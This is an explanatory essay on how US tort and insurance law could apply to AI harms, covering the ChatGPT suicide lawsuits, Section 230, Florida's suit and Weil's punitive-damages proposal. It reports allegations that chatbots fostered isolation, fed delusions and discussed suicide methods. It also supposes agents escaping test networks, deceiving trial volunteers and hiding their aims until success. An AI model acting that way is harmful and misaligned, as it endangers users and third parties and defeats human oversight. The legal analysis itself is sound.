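This is one of the main disputes in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that the chatbot worked to displace his relationships with his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

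OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

Neither point settles causation, because someone already at risk can still die as a result of later events, and 100 referrals to a helpline may not undo the effect of other replies. A jury would have to decide what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversations. It would have a very detailed record of his state of mind, but both sides could quote from that record to support their case.

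Another family seems to anticipate OpenAI's argument. The father of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, says that his son had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

In the Wan case, the alleged cause of death is partly a lack of medication. The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to epilepsy, and her blood contained a fifth of the therapeutic minimum of her medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. But she feared the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews, and OpenAI could argue that she was determined to stop taking it and would have done so without a chatbot.

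A developer could make a similar argument after a much larger disaster. If a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon, the victims would have to show that he couldn't have made it using only a search engine and a library.

### Proximate cause and the user's crime

The law does not hold people liable for every harm their carelessness causes in fact. Someone else's deliberate crime can relieve them of liability, but it usually doesn't if the crime was foreseeable, especially if the risk of that crime was what made their conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the key to your flat can't avoid liability for a burglary just because the stranger chose to commit it.

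What the developer knew about the user therefore matters. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. That defence is stronger when a chatbot only answered factual questions and the company had no reason to suspect the user's plans than it would be in the Tumbler Ridge cases, if OpenAI's employees did warn of imminent violence.

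The defence is also weaker if the chatbot helped to create the wish to commit the crime. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was a threat to him for months before the killing, according to Edelson PC (2026). If so, his crime resulted from the chatbot's replies, and it would be odd to say that the crime broke the causal link between those replies and her death.

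In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a related suit to go ahead, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that the suit need not wait for the state case, and did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible for the killing.

The first claim listed in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, which is borrowed from cases about cars and guns. It means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. Doe alleges that GPT-4o fed the delusions of her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, who then harassed her, as recounted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026).

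In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). As the order shows, the comparison with a borrowed car is partly apt, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user's access at any time, much as a car's owner can take back the keys. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model for anyone to download.

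Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, though with many exceptions. OpenAI could make this argument in *Raine* even if the jury rejected its argument about cause in fact.

### Loss

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Under the economic loss rule, courts usually refuse to compensate a stranger whose loss is purely financial. The wholesaler can claim the $300,000 for spoiled food, which is damaged property. Its claim for the $100,000 it spent restoring its systems is less certain, because courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts as property damage. A restaurant that had to close for the night because the wholesaler couldn't deliver would probably get nothing.

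This rule could bar claims for much of the harm AI agents are likely to cause. An agent that brought down a payment network for a day might cost thousands of shops that day's sales without damaging their property. The rule exists partly because such losses spread so widely that a moment's carelessness could lead to almost unlimited claims.

Courts are also cautious about claims for emotional harm alone. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued OpenAI in October 2026, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online. They may find it harder to recover damages than someone with a physical injury.

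Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. If an agent tricked a pensioner out of her savings, she could then sue the developer for negligence even without physical injury or property damage, but the restaurant might still recover nothing.

### Whether a model is a product

A plaintiff who can bring a products liability claim may not have to prove that the developer was careless. But these claims were developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend them to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. A chatbot's reply about mushrooms seems similar to those contents, although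 the app that delivers it seems closer to a physical good.

The leading ruling on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after heavy use of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. She sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando allowed almost all her claims to go ahead.

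The judge in Garcia's case treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. That is narrower than the account given by Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia and has presented the decision as a holding that Character.AI's language model is a product. Under the ruling, a missing age check counts as a product defect, while a particular sentence from a chatbot seems to count as expression. A decision to make the chatbot sound human is hard to classify, because it is a design choice whose effects consist entirely of words.

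The ruling matters to frontier developers because it addressed claims against Google, which did not run the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge as finding that Garcia's allegations supported her theory that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app. If a developer supplies a model to another company, the fact that the other company dealt with the customer may therefore not be enough to get a products claim against the developer dismissed at the outset.

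The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, before any trial. Tech Justice Law still listed the case as active in February, but Character.AI had settled one of its suits by late March, according to *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The ruling is influential but does not bind other courts, and the judge decided only that the remaining claims were sufficient to proceed, assuming the alleged facts were true.

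Products liability also has gaps that no ruling about chatbots would fill. According to Ramakrishnan, the doctrine is a bad fit for activities such as storing a model, releasing it openly, giving private access to it and using it inside the company. The doctrine therefore leaves out the theft of a model and an escape like the one that hit the wholesaler.

### What a safer design would have been

In many states, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California's rules are more favorable to plaintiffs. They can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

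The Raines claim strict products liability, negligence and wrongful death. To show that OpenAI could have built a safer product, they point to technology OpenAI already used to block requests for copyrighted material, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say OpenAI chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

In a more precise version of this argument, Wan's parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build the guardrail their daughter needed. OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec. According to IBTimes UK, users cannot override the rulebook's ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority.

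The comparison shows that a firm rule was possible, but not that it would have been better on balance. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and a chatbot that refused all of them would withhold useful answers as well as dangerous ones. A narrower rule, such as refusing to write a schedule for stopping prescription medicine, would withhold far fewer useful answers. The parents' case is stronger if they argue for such a rule.

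It may also be harder to recognise a person in danger than to spot a copied passage. Software can compare a song lyric with the original, but the same question about a drug dose might come from a nurse or from someone planning to die. Still, if OpenAI's systems were tracking Adam Raine's decline, as his parents allege, the company would struggle to argue that his danger was undetectable.

In February 2026, a California court grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A single judge handles them, so the families don't have to repeat the same preliminary arguments in each case. The Wan suit has since joined them.

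### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Technology companies have two defences that a ladder manufacturer lacks. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook.

Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information at issue. A chatbot composes its own replies, so this exception seems to cover most of what it produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much about AI-generated text during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, though his remark was not a ruling. A developer could argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. That argument is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page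 than when it talks with a teenager for months.

Plaintiffs may also be able to avoid the section by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for harm to a young woman's mental health. Her lawyers had focused on features such as infinite scroll and beauty filters rather than on what other users had posted. Harrison Dupré sees the same basic argument in the suits against AI companies. Meta and YouTube have said they will appeal, so the argument still has to hold up in a higher court.

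The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, could be a stronger defence. It can limit private lawsuits as well as government censorship. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred their claims.

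Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output in the same way. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), she refused to dismiss the tort claims on that ground. She left room for the company to raise the argument again.

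In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE supported the defendants' request for an early appeal. The judge refused the request in July 2025, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and the case then settled before an appeals court ruled on the question.

Chatbot output probably has some constitutional protection, since people use chatbots to read about politics, religion and much else. But Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and was not answering messages from a particular boy who had said he wanted to die. A court could protect chatbot output in general and still allow claims like the Raines', particularly those about missing age checks or failed safeguards.

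### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida is making many of the same claims on behalf of the public. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. Uthmeier is separately investigating possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

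Under strict products liability, Florida would not have to prove that OpenAI meant any harm, but it would have to prove a defect and that the defect caused an injury. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it calls this standard "a very low bar" for AI systems with millions of users.

Two of Florida's other claims, public nuisance and deceptive practices, may be easier to win. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health or safety, so the state can rely on harm to the community instead of proving each victim's case. Florida's deceptive practices claim seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. The same number of violations would bring penalties of $750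 million at Florida's maximum. The court in New Mexico later added a $567 million order to remedy a public nuisance.

The claim against Altman personally also generally requires proof that he took part in the alleged wrong, because company officers are not liable simply for being in charge. He has also reserved the argument that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal law about children's privacy. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

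On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WLRN reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to children in Florida. The restriction on new models would work much like a licensing rule, but a judge would impose it instead of a legislature. Hindustan Times mentioned the request in late October but reported no ruling. Eight other states had sued OpenAI by then.

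### Is frontier development abnormally dangerous?

Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove a careless act or a defect. Developers would then be strictly liable for any foreseeable harm that resulted from the activity's inherent danger. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system safe, so a developer can follow every established practice and still expose the public to serious risk.

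The Restatement (Third) of Torts requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. It also requires that the activity not be in common usage.

An injured party should be able to show easily that some risk is foreseeable. Weil points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Showing that the risk is highly significant is harder, because the signatories were worried largely about future systems and a judge would want evidence about the model in the case. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that agents can do serious damage to computers, but the Restatement requires a risk of physical harm.

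The words "everyone involved" are a problem for many claims. Blasting with dynamite can throw rubble at a passer-by even when everyone has taken reasonable care, but a chatbot can help with a massacre only if someone is planning one, and that person is not taking reasonable care. Weil's argument therefore fits an agent that escapes during a test much better than deliberate misuse by a user.

Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on whether the court describes the activity as training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do, or using them, which hundreds of millions of people do. Power lines are an unfavorable precedent for Weil. Although a single company may run all the lines in a town, courts have generally considered electricity too familiar a part of life to count as abnormally dangerous.

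The older Restatement (Second), which many courts still follow, lists six factors instead. Most of them are similar to the newer test, but one is whether the activity is suited to its location, which has little relevance to software. Another is whether the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community, and developers would argue at length that theirs do not. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits for people other than the developer.

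Weil's argument works best for a narrower activity than frontier development as a whole, such as testing autonomous agents that are known to be able to break into other people's computers. Few companies do this, the public does not take part in it, and an agent may escape even from a careful team. The wholesaler could make a respectable case that an abnormally dangerous activity spoiled its food. The Raines would have a much weaker case, because their son was using a product that millions of people use every day.

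## Harms larger than a developer or its insurer can pay

A plaintiff who wins still cannot collect more than the defendant has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. But the developer would go bankrupt after paying the first $200 billion, and its shareholders would not owe the rest. The developer's expected loss is therefore $200 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

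Suppose a precaution costing $500 million a year would halve the chance of the disaster. It would be worth buying because it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $100 million. Another precaution might halve the size of the disaster, to $1 trillion, but the developer would gain nothing from it because the developer would still lose everything if the disaster happened.

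Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, reviews the research in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. Studies of environmental damage found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care. This is partly offset because money a firm spends on care might otherwise have gone to its victims, so care effectively costs it slightly less. The offset is small when the disaster is very unlikely.

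Trout doubts that any harm insurers could cover would be too large for the biggest technology companies to pay. He puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups are more likely to be unable to pay, because much of their value lies in algorithms, reputation and staff, and California law lets the staff leave for a rival. But some start-ups have grown quickly. Trout gave Anthropic's annual revenue as about $2 billion, and by the end of July 2026 it was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

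Damages from a disaster that kills many people could exceed all these sums. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so $20 billion would cover 2,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, more than any of these companies is worth. Courts would probably award somewhat less per death because, as Weil explained on AXRP, tort damages leave out the value of a life to the person who died. Suing several companies for the same harm would increase the amount plaintiffs could recover, but by less than a factor of ten, according to Weil's comments on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

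A foreign developer with few assets in the United States may be judgment-proof even against much smaller claims. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's court judgments.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI is "practically non-compensable", meaning that nobody could collect damages for it. Such harms include disasters that bankrupt the company responsible or stop the courts from working and, at the extreme, human extinction. Weil wants courts to charge developers for these risks after smaller accidents, when the developer can still be sued and can pay.

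Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue, and compensatory damages would cover their injuries. But a system that deceives people to complete a drug trial might have done something far worse in pursuit of a larger goal, and its developer could not have been confident that it wouldn't. Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

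If deploying the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $10 million. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance of happening, the punitive award for it should be $1 billion, so that the developer's expected cost is also $10 million. Shavell makes the same adjustment for cases where some victims never sue.

### Checking the award against Weil's formula

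Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is the punitive award to a particular plaintiff.
- *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $10 million.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
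- *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk.
- *EA* is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose the accident in the drug trial does $50 million of harm and the participants count as a single plaintiff. A 1% chance of $50 million is an expected harm of $500,000, so *CP* / *CT* is 100. If this is the only kind of accident, *EP* / *EA* is 1. The award is $10 million × 100, or $1 billion, as before.

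However, Weil is inconsistent about *CT*. He defines it as expected harm, but later writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system actually did. On the second reading, *CT* is $50 million, *CP* / *CT* is 1, and the award is only $10 million. A developer with a 1% chance of paying that award would expect to pay $100,000 for a risk worth $10 million.

The same problem affects the figures in Weil's article for the Institute for Law & AI. He imagines 100 trial participants who each suffer $100,000 of harm, and a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so he awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the award would have to be ten times as large.

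The $1 billion award fits his purpose better, since he wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

The last part of the formula directs punitive damages to accidents caused by faults whose repair would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the same system might also give bad tax advice, with another $500,000 of expected harm, and that fixing this fault would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. *CT* rises to $1 million and *EA* falls to 0.5. The trial participants still receive $1 billion, and the taxpayers harmed by the bad advice receive only compensation.

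### Who estimates the probabilities

Juries would choose the figures after hearing experts from both sides. Weil wants them to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or deployed the system, and not to raise the estimate merely because an accident happened. The way the system failed may still be evidence of what the developer should have known.

He hopes that model evaluations, tests of what a system can do and tends to do, will supply some of the numbers. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system could follow it, and another the chance that it would if it could. If each chance were 1 in 1,000, the risk from that route would be 1 in 1 million. Adding up the risks from each route would give a minimum for the total risk, because the testers won't think of every route.

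Experts disagree widely about such risks. In the $10 trillion example, a defence expert who put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10 million would be arguing for an award of $100 million, and a plaintiffs' expert who put it at one in 10,000 for $100 billion.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout predicts that awards would be ad hoc and highly variable, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. Weil replies that juries only have to avoid consistently awarding too much or too little, since developers respond to the average amount they expect to pay. This is less reassuring when awards are very large, because a developer worth $200 billion will never pay the part of an award above that sum. A jury that sets the figure far too high therefore does not make up for one that sets it far too low.

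Weil also argues that regulators face the same difficulty, because they can't decide how strict a rule should be without some view of the risk. That is true, but they can often use a much rougher estimate. A $100,000 precaution that halves the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is worth requiring if that chance is anywhere above one in 50 million, but the punitive award doubles whenever the jury's estimate doubles.

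The economist Robin Hanson has proposed giving juries less discretion by using a fixed formula. It would take a list of ways AI could kill everyone and increase the award with each one that applied to the case. Weil considers that formula arbitrary and doubts that whether an item applies is a yes-or-no question. He would accept a better formula if someone devised one, and a legislature could then require juries to use it.

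### Legal limits on the award

Current law would not allow the punitive damages Weil proposes in most cases. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and a careful developer with a risky model has shown neither. Weil says there is also no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but probably won't, partly because they could not easily make an exception for AI alone. A state legislature could change the rules by statute.

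The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple sued their insurer for refusing to settle claims against them over a fatal car crash. Utah's highest court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the punitive award, holding that few such awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. It suggested that the limit might be much lower when the compensation is substantial.

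In the example above, the $1 billion award is 20 times the $50 million in compensation, so a limit of nine times would cut it to $450 million. The cut would be proportionally larger with Weil's own figures, because $20 million is 200 times $100,000. Total punitive damages for the 100 participants would fall from $2 billion to $90 million.

The Court has sometimes considered harm that a defendant only risked. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because TXO's scheme could have cost Alliance millions. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Alliance, which faced the potential loss, was a party to the case. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all the people endangered in Weil's example are outside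 the case.

Weil replied on AXRP that a statute might address much of the Court's concern if it specified in advance what developers could owe. Advance notice would meet the objection that a huge award takes the defendant by surprise. But the Court also objected to awards out of proportion to the plaintiff's harm, and notice does not change the proportion.

A statute could also specify who receives the award. A participant with a $100,000 injury does not need $20 million in compensation, and Weil proposes putting part of the award into an AI safety fund.

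### Catastrophes without a smaller accident

Weil's remedy also depends on developers expecting smaller accidents, which he calls warning shots, though not all of them have to happen. In his Noema article, Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, courts can charge developers for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are ten, the limit is ten times that loss.

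In the $10 trillion example, the developer can afford the award because the accident is 10,000 times as likely as the catastrophe. If the accident had only a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening, the award would have to be $1 trillion. A developer worth $200 billion could not pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

Some dangerous systems might give no warning. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried about a system capable enough to do terrible things and get away with them. Weil replied that such a system might still try too early and fail, or might care only about its immediate task and not mind getting caught. He said he does not know how common such cases will be. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a real case of limited harm that could have been worse, but it is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could hide its aims until it was sure of success.

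If warning shots turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

A developer could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. For example, it might train its system not to deceive trial volunteers but leave in place whatever would lead the system to seize control of a computer network.

Weil accepts that this could happen, but his formula partly guards against it. If the developer halves the chance of the accident and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award doubles to $2 billion. The developer's expected punitive damages stay at $10 million, so it saves only on compensation. This works only if the court uses expected harm for *CT*. If it used actual harm, the award would stay at $10 million, and halving the chance of the accident would also halve the developer's expected punitive damages.

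Under either reading, a developer that eliminated every compensable accident would owe no punitive damages, however dangerous its system remained. Weil also answers that courts should give heavy weight to *EP*, so that large awards follow only accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This reduces the reward for superficial fixes if the experts can identify them.

### Insurance that scales with capability

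Weil's framework, which he was still presenting in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026), also includes compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could not deploy the model without insurance for that amount or enough capital of its own to pay it. More capable models would need more cover. Weil would also apply the rule to training, with the amount of cover based on the capabilities the developer expected the model to have.

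The agent service in the earlier example has a 2% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage, which $10 million of monitoring would cut to 0.8%. A start-up with only $100 million to lose would expect to lose $2 million a year without the monitoring, so it wouldn't spend $10 million to reduce that loss. If the start-up had to insure the full $2 billion, a premium equal to the expected damages would be $40 million without monitoring and $16 million with it, so spending $10 million on monitoring would save $24 million in premiums.

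The start-up would also have to pay from the day it launched the service, even if its founders thought the danger was imaginary.

This depends on the insurer being able to check the monitoring and adjust the premium. If it charged everyone the same premium, the start-up would have even less reason to take care than before, because someone else would pay for its accidents. Insurers try to control this problem, which economists call moral hazard, with inspections, safety conditions and deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of a loss.

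Insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. Trout describes how American car insurers jointly funded an institute that researches safer designs and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. He also cites a study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes when firms can't pay the damages they owe. But critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information.

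Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophes that harm people other than a developer's customers. He would prefer the major developers to share one specialised mutual insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with a "pure captive", an insurer that it alone owns. His employer could benefit from compulsory insurance, although he states that it did not fund the research.

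Insurance cannot cover every possible harm. Trout's $20 billion limit is 1% of the $2 trillion disaster, and Weil gave a lower limit on AXRP, about $10 billion. The surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, which has to support every policy they write, is about $1.1 trillion. If a regulator required coverage for a $2 trillion harm, no developer could buy it, and the rule would effectively ban the model. If the regulator required only as much coverage as insurers sell, the developer would still have no reason to care about harm beyond its coverage and its own assets. Weil would let developers show how much insurance they can get, and use punitive damages to address the risks above that level.

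California courts, however, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. Unless the legislature changed that rule, insurers there would have no reason to include the risk of a punitive award in their premiums.

### What insurers covered in 2025 and 2026

Few policies mentioned AI at all when Trout surveyed the market in 2025. A developer might still have been able to claim under several kinds of ordinary business insurance:

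- Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built agent gave false information or wrote faulty code.
- Commercial general liability insurance might pay if an agent built into a physical product injured someone or damaged property.
- Some cyber policies might pay if an agent created a security flaw or made a data breach worse, though this was unusual.

Insurance brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. Where the wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the customer. Insurers remembered having to pay for computer attacks under policies that never mentioned them, and some began to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

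Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer will pay for a single error. If a developer had $5 million of cover per claim and one fault led to 50 lawsuits, the insurer would pay $5 million in total.

### The Price-Anderson Act

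The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plant operators to carry insurance and capped their liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three tiers of cover. Ordinary insurers provide about $500 million, the industry collectively about $13 billion, and the government deals with anything above that. Claims go to the plant's operator, and victims do not have to prove fault, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

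In the second tier, each operator would have to help pay for an accident at someone else's plant, so it would have some reason to care how its rivals run their plants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes similar tiers for AI catastrophes. In return for covering the largest losses, the government could charge premiums or require developers to improve their security and disclose more.

The act shows that Congress can get a dangerous industry to pool far more cover than an ordinary policy provides. It is much weaker evidence that insurance makes companies careful, because regulators were also imposing detailed safety rules on the same plants, and the government's fees did not depend on how safe a plant was. Trout points out that the government calculated the fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. No accident has yet been large enough to draw on the second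 tier, so the pool is untested.

Copying the arrangement for AI would raise further problems. The first two tiers together would cover less than 1% of a $2 trillion disaster. The owners of dozens of reactors contribute to the nuclear pool, but only a handful of developers would fund an AI pool, and a disaster at one company might frighten investors away from all of them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and developers could disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

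Weil opposes a cap on developers' liability. He thinks the Price-Anderson model makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can order precautions that an operator with capped liability has too little reason to take. Nobody knows how to write equivalent rules for very capable AI systems.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, is more positive about the nuclear precedent. He thinks insurers can help produce better risk estimates and safer designs, but can't fully replace regulation. For risks that no insurer will take, he proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous the model is. The fee for a run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would be $10 million.

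The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay respondents more when their answer was more common than the group had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when calculating its fee. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

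The fee would not depend on a warning shot, and the limits on punitive damages would not apply to it. But the government would have to estimate a model's risk in advance, and Weil and Arnold reject taxes on AI risk because they doubt anyone can make that estimate. Yet a jury applying Weil's formula would have to estimate the same risk as it stood before the accident, though it would have the failed system as additional evidence.

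## Whether liability makes firms safer, more secretive or less inventive

Juries, insurers and regulators need to know how dangerous a model is, and much of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests. Ramakrishnan argues that the risk of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason not to run those tests, or not to publish the results.

### A reason not to look

Suppose a developer's safety team finds that a new agent sometimes tries to break out of its test network. The team writes a report, but the company carries on with the agent, which later escapes and damages the food wholesaler's servers. If the wholesaler sues, it can use the report as evidence that this agent could have caused the damage, which may otherwise be hard to prove. The report also shows that the company knew of the danger, so a jury may decide that the company was reckless and award punitive damages. If the team had never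 run the test, the wholesaler would have no such report.

Ramakrishnan thinks companies in this position have a reason to avoid testing and, if they do find a problem, not to weigh it carefully, disclose it or investigate further. Bad publicity would discourage testing and disclosure even if nobody could sue, but the risk of lawsuits discourages them further. Lawyers who handle cases about toxic substances know this pattern well.

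Federal agencies can demand tests or recalls from makers of chemicals and cars. AI developers have no comparable regulator, although California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest ones to write and publish safety protocols. Ramakrishnan finds the lack of a regulator particularly troubling because society relies on developers to discover poorly understood risks, such as a system evading human control.

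### When testing still pays

Failing to run an obvious test can be negligent, and a good test record is a defence. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

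An invented example shows how these incentives compare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If left unrepaired, the flaw has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $10 million and cut the chance of damage to 2%.

Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million. With it, society bears $1 million for the test, an expected $1 million for repairs and an expected $2 million of remaining harm. The total is $4 million, so the test is well worth running.

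Now suppose that victims could prove their case only 30% of the time without the developer's test records, but could always prove what happened with them. The developer's expected costs are as follows:

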